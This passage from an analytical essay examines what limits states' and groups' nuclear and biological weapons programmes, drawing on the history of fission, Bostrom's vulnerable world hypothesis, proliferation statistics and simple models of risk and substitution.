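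Montgomery raises a different doubt about the Soviet case. The programme had so many troubles that he wonders how it produced anything useful, so we can't tell from its failure to make new kinds of weapon whether the science was too hard or the management too bad. He also asks why governments shouldn't let their enemies waste effort on weapons that are so hard to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this because a group working in better conditions may succeed where another failed. She claims only that such weapons are hard to make and that the difficulty depends on circumstances.

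Hymans says that her findings and his own should increase confidence in both. The agreement adds a little confidence, because the two studied different weapons and she did her own interviews, but both expected to find that management matters, and neither had many cases. The two books show convincingly that money, equipment and clever scientists are not enough. They show less clearly how much of any particular failure came from poor organisation and how much from war, weak industry or foreign pressure.

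### Text, skill and group learning

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the lack of "intellectual capital" the greatest barrier to biological weapons. Her view is close to that of people who regard intelligence as the main constraint, but she divides cognitive capacity into parts that a programme gets in different ways. It can get written knowledge by reading or spying. Its members gain skill through practice, preferably with a teacher. The group learns only if people share what they find out and stay long enough to build on it.

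A programme can have plenty of written information, practical skill or sharing of that skill, and very little of the others. Soviet bomb designers had excellent written information from Fuchs but had to develop the skill themselves. The Soviet biological programme had skilled people in some institutes, but the rest of the programme learned little from them. Aum Shinrikyo had educated members but never built up much of the relevant skill. Adding a brilliant scientist would have had a different effect in each case, and probably the smallest in the Soviet biological programme, which already had brilliant scientists but kept their work closed off.

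Intelligence still helps with organisation and practical skill. A quick learner needs fewer attempts to acquire a skill, and a good manager solves problems by thinking, as Groves and Nie did. Some people now claim that AI systems can pass on tacit knowledge, which would make the distinction between written knowledge and practical skill less important. But some of the failures in these programmes did not come from a lack of intelligence in any form. The Iraqi regime had competent biologists and replaced them with loyal ones because it valued loyalty more than competence.

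## Chance discovery as what decides

Every explanation so far starts from a weapon that somebody already knows is possible. Chance matters before that point. One kind of luck is whether nature allows a weapon to exist and how hard it is to make, which could explain why building a nuclear weapon takes a large plant. The other is when people discover that the weapon is possible. That timing could explain why the first bomb was American and was ready in 1945.

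### What nature permits

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, though MacKenzie and Spinardi would qualify that claim. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

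Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed no fissile material, only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

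In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't keep the secret, because his colleagues won't stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining lets more people know. Even if he and Einstein persuade Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists work out what the government is afraid of, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves. Confiscating glass and batteries would hardly work either, because both are everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In the optimistic ending, the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, they fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make another bomb.

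The thought experiment leads to his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
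- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the combined share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

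A weapon that is harder to make than the one in the story can still threaten civilization if it kills enough people. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But a single group could kill billions if the same effort produced a sufficiently deadly biological agent.

Bostrom's claim about luck makes more sense as a claim about ignorance, since physicists don't know of any way the laws of physics could have turned out differently. In 1933 nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make, and physicists would have done much the same research if it had been very easy. They were still relying on uncertain calculations years later. In 1942 Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists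 expected a test explosion of six megatons, or eight at most, and got fifteen. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom calls it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not in the earlier one.

The easiest weapons are less plausible than Bostrom's story suggests. Lightning has struck sand and metal-bearing rock for billions of years without setting off a nuclear explosion, so many simple combinations have already occurred in nature without disaster. Bostrom makes a similar point when he notes that human civilisation could probably never have arisen if the climate had been extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. This natural record is good evidence against a bomb made from household objects. It is much weaker evidence against a dangerous invention that needs a small modern laboratory, because things that people must first purify or build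 don't occur in nature.

The materials explanation depends on this kind of luck. Governments can guard fissile material only because it happens to be hard to produce.

### The discovery of fission

In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, but he didn't know which element, if any, could sustain one. A chain reaction needs a nucleus that releases more than one neutron when a neutron hits it, so that each reaction can set off others. He applied for a patent in 1934, assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and searched for a suitable element without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there no longer seemed to be any point in maintaining the patent.

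Other physicists had been experimenting with the right element, uranium, since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons and obtained several radioactive products. The group thought that some of these were new elements heavier than uranium, because physicists assumed that a neutron could chip only small pieces off a nucleus. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected that they had not ruled out lighter elements, and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She did not test this, and hardly anyone took the idea seriously. Groups in Berlin and Paris spent much of the next four years studying supposed new elements, most of which were fragments of uranium nuclei. Emilio Segrè, one of Fermi's colleagues, wrote decades later that he still couldn't explain why everyone had been so blind.

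In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the products was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had worked with him until she fled Germany that summer. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch, who later wrote the memorandum with Peierls, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and that the split must have released a great deal of energy.

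The first nuclear test came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The same interval after the Rome experiments would have put the first bomb in early 1941, when Germany controlled much of Europe and the United States had not entered the war. For this reason, historians and physicists have often called the delay fortunate. If the discovery had come four years later, the same interval would have put the first bomb in 1949, and the Second World War would have ended without one.

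These dates are illustrative, since the interval would probably have been different. It was short because a world war made the American government willing to pay for a huge industrial effort, and no government had that reason in 1934. Germany could have started earlier, but it was already driving out many of its physicists, and it never began industrial production even during the war. Scientists might have published freely for several peaceful years, so several countries would have had the same knowledge when war came. A difference of a few years could plausibly have changed who got the bomb first and whether anybody used it in that war, but there is much less reason to think it would have left the world without nuclear weapons today.

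### Would somebody else have found it?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that most discoveries do not depend on one person. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traces the modern version of this argument to a handful of social scientists, including William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who published a list of about 150 cases in 1922. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

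In 1961 the sociologist Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that appear to have had a single discoverer. Once a finding is widely known, nobody has much reason to discover it again, so a single discoverer doesn't show that others would have failed. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Merton himself called it "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014).

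The 1922 list also includes some loose matches. It credits both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace published forty-one years later and in more scientific detail. Three botanists rediscovered Mendel's results on heredity in 1900, thirty-five years after he reported them. That is enough to show that heredity would have been understood eventually, but a delay of thirty-five years, or even three, would matter a great deal to a government at war.

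Merton qualified his slogan by saying that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". A list of multiple discoveries leaves out the scientists who worked on the same problem and failed, so it can't show how many scientists, and of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely by a given date. Merton also denied that geniuses are dispensable. He argued that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of other scientists.

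Recent studies use much larger collections of papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for cases in which several papers displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited one of the new papers instead of the old one. They concluded that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, which supports Merton's main argument. But two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery, so the method probably counts some cases that a historian would reject as multiples.

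*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the number of simultaneous discoveries depends on how they are counted. The researchers checked 80 papers and counted 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those 64 the same people had reported their findings in more than one paper. That left 34 independent ones. The researchers were testing whether a computer method could pick out such papers, so neither figure shows how common simultaneous discoveries are in science as a whole.

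How often a discovery is missed depends on whether scientists work independently. The simplest model, a Poisson model, assumes that discoverers arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Suppose that each discovery that is ready to be made attracts an average of one discoverer per decade. In any given decade, about 37 per cent of these discoveries would be missed, another 37 per cent would have one discoverer, and 26 per cent would have two or more. Li and colleagues found that real multiple discoveries are not independent, and that a few attract far more discoverers than the model predicts.

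The history of fission shows that scientists can miss things together as well as find them together. If the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris had each had an independent, even chance of recognising fission in any one year, all three would have missed it for four years only about once in 4,000 times. Fission may have been much harder to recognise than it looks in hindsight, but a shared assumption that misled all three groups probably explains much of the delay. They read one another's papers and interpreted their results in the same way, so their work amounted to fewer than three independent attempts. The neglect of Noddack's suggestion fits another of Merton's observations, that scientists can overlook a published idea until somebody else arrives at it.

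Once physicists gave up that assumption, the next steps came quickly. Laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it. By the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and Fermi's and Szilard's groups in New York had separately found that fission releases extra neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Szilard asked the others to keep this secret, but Joliot's group published. If it hadn't, somebody else probably would have before long.

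Individuals can still affect when a discovery arrives. People sometimes justify risky research by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work made no difference to the timing of a discovery, it would be a waste of time and money. He thinks even a month's difference could matter if a technology is dangerous until people develop a defence against it.

### The urn as arithmetic

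Suppose that every draw from Bostrom's urn has the same chance *p* of producing a black ball, whatever came before. The chance that one draw is safe is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* draws are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one black ball is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a black ball per draw | After 100 draws | After 1,000 draws | After 10,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
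| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Even if the chance per draw is small, the cumulative chance becomes large if people draw often enough. But the formula doesn't give the value of *p* or define what counts as a draw. If every patent counted, *n* would be far larger than if only major new technologies did, and *p* would have to be correspondingly smaller.

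In this model, more intelligence increases the number of draws per year. A civilisation that draws ten balls a year takes a century to make 1,000 draws, while one that draws a hundred a year takes a decade. If each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a black ball, both have a 63 per cent chance of having drawn one after 1,000 draws, but the faster civilisation reaches that level of risk sooner. If the urn holds a fixed number of balls and people eventually draw them all, speed has no effect on whether they draw a black one.

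Intelligence can change the final risk if it helps people avoid black balls or survive them. Suppose better foresight let people leave half the black balls in the urn, or better institutions let them survive half the ones they drew. The effective chance per draw would fall to one in 2,000, and the risk over 1,000 draws would fall from 63 to about 39 per cent.

The date still matters to anyone who cares specifically about the next hundred years. If the same improvement came with a tenfold increase in speed, the civilisation would make 10,000 draws in a century, and its risk over that century would be about 99 per cent. Whether intelligence makes the century safer therefore depends on how much it improves people's judgement compared with how much it speeds them up. Neither number can be worked out from the urn model.

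### Clues and antidotes

Bostrom accepts that real inventions are not blind, independent draws, and he suggests several changes to the urn. The balls could have textures that give a clue to their colour, and strings could tie some together, so that pulling one brings others. The urn could be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. Many people would be reaching in at once. With these changes, people can choose to slow down work that looks dangerous and speed up work that looks protective.

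*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that faster progress could make the world safer because the urn also contains protective inventions, such as cheap, effective vaccines that would reduce the danger from bioterrorism. If every black ball has an antidote, the danger lies in drawing the black ball first. If the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, drawing one at a time gives an even chance of disaster, and drawing both together removes that risk.

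This is right about two balls, but drawing balls together helps much less in a larger urn. Suppose that 100 balls include one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote. If they draw ten at a time, the two will seldom come out together, so that chance is still about 45 per cent. Even drawing fifty at a time lowers it only to about 25 per cent.

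The essay's argument about speed is stronger when a black ball does not destroy civilisation at once. Suppose a new technology carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year until people find a defence. If that takes forty years, the total risk is about 33 per cent, but if faster research cuts the wait to twenty years, it is about 18 per cent. Speed helps because the danger builds up with time, while the amount of research needed for a defence stays the same. It would help less if the defence depended on laws, treaties or habits, which can't change as fast as research advances.

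The essay also assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, which would mean that every black ball has an antidote. Bostrom doesn't accept this, and thinks nuclear weapons may be a case where no protective technology is possible. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Deterrence, agreements and controls on nuclear material have provided most of the protection. These count as inventions in Bostrom's very broad sense, but faster research would not necessarily have produced them sooner.

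Choosing which research to pursue is difficult too. The essay notes that research can have unexpected results. For example, a cheaper way to make vaccines can also make it easier to produce pathogens. A ban on a technology with both peaceful and military uses may stop law-abiding companies while hostile governments carry on. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they do not show that choosing is worse than leaving discovery to chance. The essay itself supports individual researchers who avoid work that looks obviously dangerous.

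### Survival as evidence

Civilisation's survival so far may be only modest evidence that *p* is very low. Suppose that people have made 1,000 draws. They would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all if *p* were one in 1,000, and about a 90 per cent chance if it were one in 10,000. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by about two and a half to one.

It may be weaker still, because anyone able to do the calculation will find that civilisation has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how much this effect matters. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have noticed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

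The objection also depends on what counts as a disaster. It is strongest for human extinction, which would leave no observers. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a much smaller disaster, the death of 15 per cent of the population, which survivors could record. Nobody has recorded a disaster of that size caused by a new invention, which is reasonable evidence that inventions so far have not been that dangerous. It is weaker evidence about future inventions, which may differ greatly from past ones.

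Near misses avoid much of the problem, because people survive to study them. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on such incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low. Their dispute is about how well states handled a technology they already had, so settling it would not determine *p*.

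## Do states lack the means or the wish?

All five explanations concern what stops a state that wants a nuclear or biological weapon from getting one. Many political scientists would first ask whether states want these weapons, because most of the states able to build nuclear weapons have never done so. If those states don't want the bomb, differences in capability explain little about who has it.

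Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on nuclear plants support this view, since twenty-one of their thirty-one capable countries never acquired a nuclear weapon. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reports that fifteen of the twenty-one also had nuclear power programmes. By the coding it uses, ten of those fifteen never pursued a bomb: Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden and Yugoslavia. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, but its governments have refused nuclear weapons for decades.

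The figures probably slightly overstate how common abstention was. Producing fissile material is only part of making a bomb, and some of these countries had only small plants. The coding is also open to dispute, since Hymans lists Yugoslavia as a failed weapons project.

Whether a government wants a bomb also depends on how much it would cost. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." They also quote Bhutto, who said in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. Both men may not have been frank, since Brazil's navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the time and Bhutto wanted to buy American weapons. But a country that would accept a cheap bomb may well refuse an expensive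 one, so it can seem not to want a bomb when it actually lacks the means.

Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build nuclear weapons. It must face a serious threat that its allies don't fully protect it against, and it must be strong or well protected enough that its enemies won't attack before the bomb is ready. Opportunity in their sense is largely military, so a state with excellent engineers and plenty of uranium may still lack it.

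### Why governments want the bomb

In a 1996 article, Sagan set out three models of why states build nuclear weapons, and later scholars have used them as a starting point. In the most familiar, the security model, a government builds a bomb because a rival, especially a nuclear-armed one, threatens it and it can't count on an ally. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to both superpowers, India to China, and Pakistan to India.

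Sagan thought this chain too neat, because a historian who already knows that a state built a bomb can nearly always find a threat to explain it. In his domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular people inside the state, such as scientists who want laboratories, officers who want budgets and politicians who want votes. In his norms model, the bomb symbolizes what kind of country a state is. France wanted to remain a great power, and Ukraine gave up the weapons it had inherited partly to show that it was a responsible new state.

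The models are compatible, and *Why Do States Build*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, combines them. It proposes that a threatened state will build a bomb when the domestic and normative pressures for one outweigh those against. Its example is India, which went from championing disarmament to testing a nuclear device in about a decade. This describes India reasonably well, but there is no unit for measuring these pressures, so it is hard to tell which are stronger until a state has made its choice.

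Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) links states' nuclear choices to how their leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment have more to lose from the sanctions and alarm that a bomb project causes than leaders who depend on nationalism, protected industries and the army. This helps explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, although they are in a dangerous region and have the engineers to build them, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued them.

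India tested weapons in 1998, seven years after it began opening its economy, which looks like a counterexample to Solingen's theory. Solingen can answer that India's programme dated from a more closed period, and that stopping is harder than never starting. A more serious difficulty is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had American protection and came under American pressure. According to Miller, Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most wanted to accept them, because they expected nuclear plants to soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Solingen's theory predicts this sort of calculation, but the officials gave in to a threat, which is different from not wanting the bomb.

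### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after taking office in 1989. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the dismantled bombs in 1993.

Each of Sagan's models can plausibly explain why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. De Klerk's government expected to lose power to the black majority, and some of its members may not have wanted to leave a bomb to their successors. The government also wanted the world to accept South Africa again. Because all of this happened within about three years, we can't tell from this case which motive mattered most.

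South Africa's case shows that a state can give up nuclear weapons without losing the ability to make them, since the country knew more about making bombs in 1989 than ever before. Sanctions also became a stronger reason to disarm. Miller writes that South African leaders had earlier seen no point in halting the programme to escape sanctions, because foreign governments were punishing apartheid as well. Once the government meant to end apartheid, giving up the bombs could help the country return to world trade.

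### What the statistics show

Researchers have tried to separate means from motives by comparing many countries statistically. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded when each explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. They counted a country as exploring if it seriously considered the idea, and as pursuing if it went further, such as by making a cabinet-level decision or working on technology with no other use. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't already taken it, and a second method that compares the stages.

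Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and low integration into the world economy. Development mainly affects what a country can do, while threats, guarantees and trade mainly affect what its government wants. A poor country became more likely to seek the bomb as its economy grew, but beyond a certain level of wealth further growth made it less likely. The link with trade fits Solingen's theory, although sanctions may also reduce trade for a country that seeks the bomb.

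Jo and Gartzke (2007) used yearly data up to 1992 to analyse separately which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which had weapons, allowing for the fact that only states with programmes can get weapons. Security concerns helped to predict both. Technical capability also helped to predict which states had programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict which had weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to have programmes, but states that don't want the bomb are also more likely to sign.

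Miller's study gives the clearest idea of how large the effects are. It uses 6,198 observations, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance per year of starting to pursue a bomb, compared with 0.25 per cent for other countries. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed. Countries with a reactor built or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance, compared with 0.20 per cent for the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level, though the second came fairly close.

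Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller ran nine logistic regressions, most of which controlled for such differences. The estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative in seven of them and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, a nuclear energy programme multiplied the odds of starting to pursue a bomb by 1.4, while basic industrial capacity, measured by steel and electricity, multiplied them by 7.24.

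That second figure counts against the view that capability explains little. Governments seldom build steelworks in order to get a bomb, so it would be hard to argue that the wish for weapons produced the industry. But seven times a small probability can still be fairly small. Suppose a country without much industry had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and an industrial country 0.7 per cent. Over fifty years, about 5 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second would start one, so most industrial countries would not have tried, even though industry made them much more likely to.

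Miller attributes the weak effect of nuclear energy on the spread of nuclear weapons to its political consequences. Among states pursuing weapons, those with energy programmes faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for the others. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for a bomb, but came to depend so heavily on American supplies that Washington could use the programme to discourage it from building one. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a weapon, because doing so might disrupt their own plans. In both countries, nuclear energy increased the ability to build a weapon but also gave influential people a reason not to.

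Fuhrmann takes the opposite view of civilian nuclear help. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he used more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving help were also more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The two men disagree partly because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor, so they got whatever training came with the agreement without acquiring an industry to protect. Both findings could therefore be true. But some governments may have signed agreements because they already wanted a bomb, which would exaggerate the effect Fuhrmann found.

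### Starting and finishing

By Bleek's count, about one state in eleven has launched a nuclear weapons programme, but more than half of those succeeded. Most states have never tested whether they could build a weapon. Political leaders decide whether to start, and they give heavy weight to threats, allies and the risk of sanctions. Finishing depends much more on engineers, managers, money and whether foreign governments interfere. This may be why Jo and Gartzke found that different factors predicted which states had programmes and which had weapons.

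Selection makes it hard to tell how much capability affects whether a state starts a weapons program and whether it finishes one. If governments only started when they expected to succeed, nearly all the starters would be capable, and capability would seem to have little effect on which of them finished. Height is a similarly poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because short people rarely become professionals. Selection can also hide the effect of poverty on which governments start. A government that knows it could never build a bomb has no reason to debate one, so researchers record it as uninterested.

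Miller's percentages also imply only fifteen programme starts, one of them in a country with a working power reactor. That country was Argentina, which Hymans believes never wanted a bomb. Countries with working reactors started programmes at a lower rate than other countries, but if one more of the fifteen starts had been in such a country, their rate would have been higher.

Studies of whether states that pursue nuclear weapons succeed in getting them have the same problem. Among the seventeen states that Miller counts as pursuing weapons since 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium began work on a power reactor there but closed the site after a year. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates change from 44 and 37.5 per cent to 50 and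 about 29 per cent. Whether energy programmes appear to give a substantial advantage therefore depends on how this one case is classified.

Researchers have nevertheless reported more than thirty significant predictors of proliferation, about twice the number of starts in Miller's data. Most have not held up well when tested against one another. Analysts at PNNL, an American government laboratory, built forecasting models using Singh and Way's categories and tested them on past years, because too few states were then in any stage of proliferation for a good test. Using past years adds observations, but a state that pursues a bomb for fifteen years still counts as only one case.

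More countries and better methods would not solve every problem. Secret programmes may be missing from the data, and governments sometimes build up nuclear capacity because they want the option of a weapon. Miller tried to address the second problem by comparing each year's reactors with programmes that began a year later. This ensures that the reactors came first, but it doesn't help with a country like Sweden, where officials wanted both nuclear capacity and the option of a weapon from the beginning. In *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan credits case studies and statistics with showing how varied the motives are, but finds serious gaps in what scholars know.

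### Two decisions about biological weapons

No comparable numbers exist for biological weapons, but two decisions made a few years apart are almost as informative. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. It had run the programme for twenty-seven years and had working weapons, so a lack of means can't explain why it stopped.

The United States had several reasons to end its biological weapons programme. Nuclear weapons already deterred its enemies, and the armed forces had little use for weapons whose effects were slow and hard to predict. American officials also worried that their own research might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale, and a rich nuclear power stood to gain if everybody gave such weapons up. Nuclear deterrence weakened the motive for keeping the programme, but the military's lack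 of interest was partly about capability. If the programme had produced weapons that generals liked, Nixon might have found it much harder to end.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards decided to expand its biological weapons programme in secret, setting up a large new organisation called Biopreparat. Like the United States, it had a nuclear arsenal, and its biological programme had by then achieved about as much as the American one. The two states therefore made opposite choices despite having similar means and a similar deterrent.

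Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped, which would fit the security model. But leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, also wanted military money for molecular biology, where the Soviet Union had fallen far behind after decades of political interference. That is close to Sagan's domestic politics model. Many of the relevant archives remain closed, so historians rely heavily on the recollections of people who worked in the programme and can't say with much confidence how much each motive mattered.

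In a 2014 study of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang found that states often pursued them at the same time but became less interested in chemical and biological weapons once they had nuclear ones. The American decision to give up biological weapons fits that pattern, but the Soviet biological programme, the largest in history, does not. A data set compiled from public records in 1988 would have missed that programme and listed the Soviet Union as a country that had renounced biological weapons.

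### States reconsidering abstention

South Korea is the latent state that most openly discusses building nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that it might have to do so if the threat from North Korea grew, but three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for closer American consultation. For years, polls have found that about seven in ten South Koreans favour a national bomb. When Victor Cha surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists for an American think tank in 2024, only about a third agreed. These specialists may have thought harder about the effect of sanctions on an economy that depends on exports, as Solingen would expect.

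Leaders and officials in other countries have also raised the idea of nuclear weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at options involving nuclear weapons, although the discussion there has mostly been about French protection. In December 2025 an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government hurriedly restated its policy against them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that his country would need a bomb if Iran got one. South Korea and Japan could probably build one if they decided to, while Saudi Arabia would first have to acquire most of the means.

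Recent wars have given governments reasons both to want nuclear weapons and to fear trying to get them. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up its inherited weapons. Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which had no bomb, but have left nuclear-armed North Korea alone. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argued that the ability to build a bomb, known as nuclear latency, can itself deter enemies and provide bargaining power. Latency did not protect Iran, whose nuclear plants instead gave its enemies targets. Debs and Monteiro describe this danger for states without enough strength or protection.

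American influence over allies' nuclear choices may be weakening too. Miller cited a 2017 count in which only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, so threats to cut off nuclear supplies are less effective than they were in the 1970s. He thought Washington could use trade, aid and security commitments as leverage instead. But doubts about those security commitments have done much to revive the debate in South Korea and Europe, so he may have been too optimistic.

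None of these governments is known to have decided to build a bomb. But the evidence suggests that if South Korea or Japan acquires nuclear weapons, the cause is more likely to be a change in what its leaders want than a technical advance.

### When capability matters most

Capability matters most when a weapon is being invented, because there is no earlier design to copy or foreign supplier to turn to. Wartime Britain wanted an atomic bomb but couldn't spare the factories.

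The means also matter a great deal to poor or badly run states whose rulers want the weapon. A lack of desire doesn't explain well why Libya failed for so long to get it. Such states can be the hardest to dissuade with economic threats, because they often trade little and their rulers don't depend on exporters for support.

Lack of means is even more clearly the main limit on small groups that want to kill thousands. They have no power stations to keep supplied with fuel and usually no territory to defend, so most of what restrains South Korea doesn't apply to them. Amodei may be right that very few people want to use such weapons, but treaties are unlikely to deter those who do. Greater capability would change little for Japan or Germany unless their governments decided to build weapons, and then it would mostly reduce the time they needed.

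## Can more intelligence replace the other inputs?

A state or group short of materials, factories or skilled staff might try to compensate by being cleverer. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, but the result depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured for weapons programmes.

### Thinking and everything else

The constant elasticity of substitution function gives a project's output as (½C^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where C is cognitive capacity and K is everything else the project uses, including materials, plant, labour and time. Here both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows the factor by which output rises if cognitive capacity grows and K stays the same.

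| Elasticity | Output formula | Cognition × 10 | Cognition × 100 | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2CK ÷ (C + K) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | √(CK) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | ((√C + √K) ÷ 2)² | 4.3 | 30 | none |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a weapons programme with ten times the cognitive capacity and the same other inputs would produce less than twice as much. If it lost more than half of those other inputs, no increase in cognitive capacity could restore its output. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the cognitive capacity would make up for losing nine-tenths of the other inputs. At 2, four times the capacity would make up for losing all of them, which implies that a capable enough team could build a bomb without materials or equipment.

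That last result can't be right for fissile material. Even an elasticity of 1 is too high, because it would mean that a clever enough team could build a bomb with any amount of uranium, however small. A higher elasticity is more believable for money or labour, since a good plan can save a lot of both. K therefore combines inputs that intelligence can partly replace with fissile material, which it can't.

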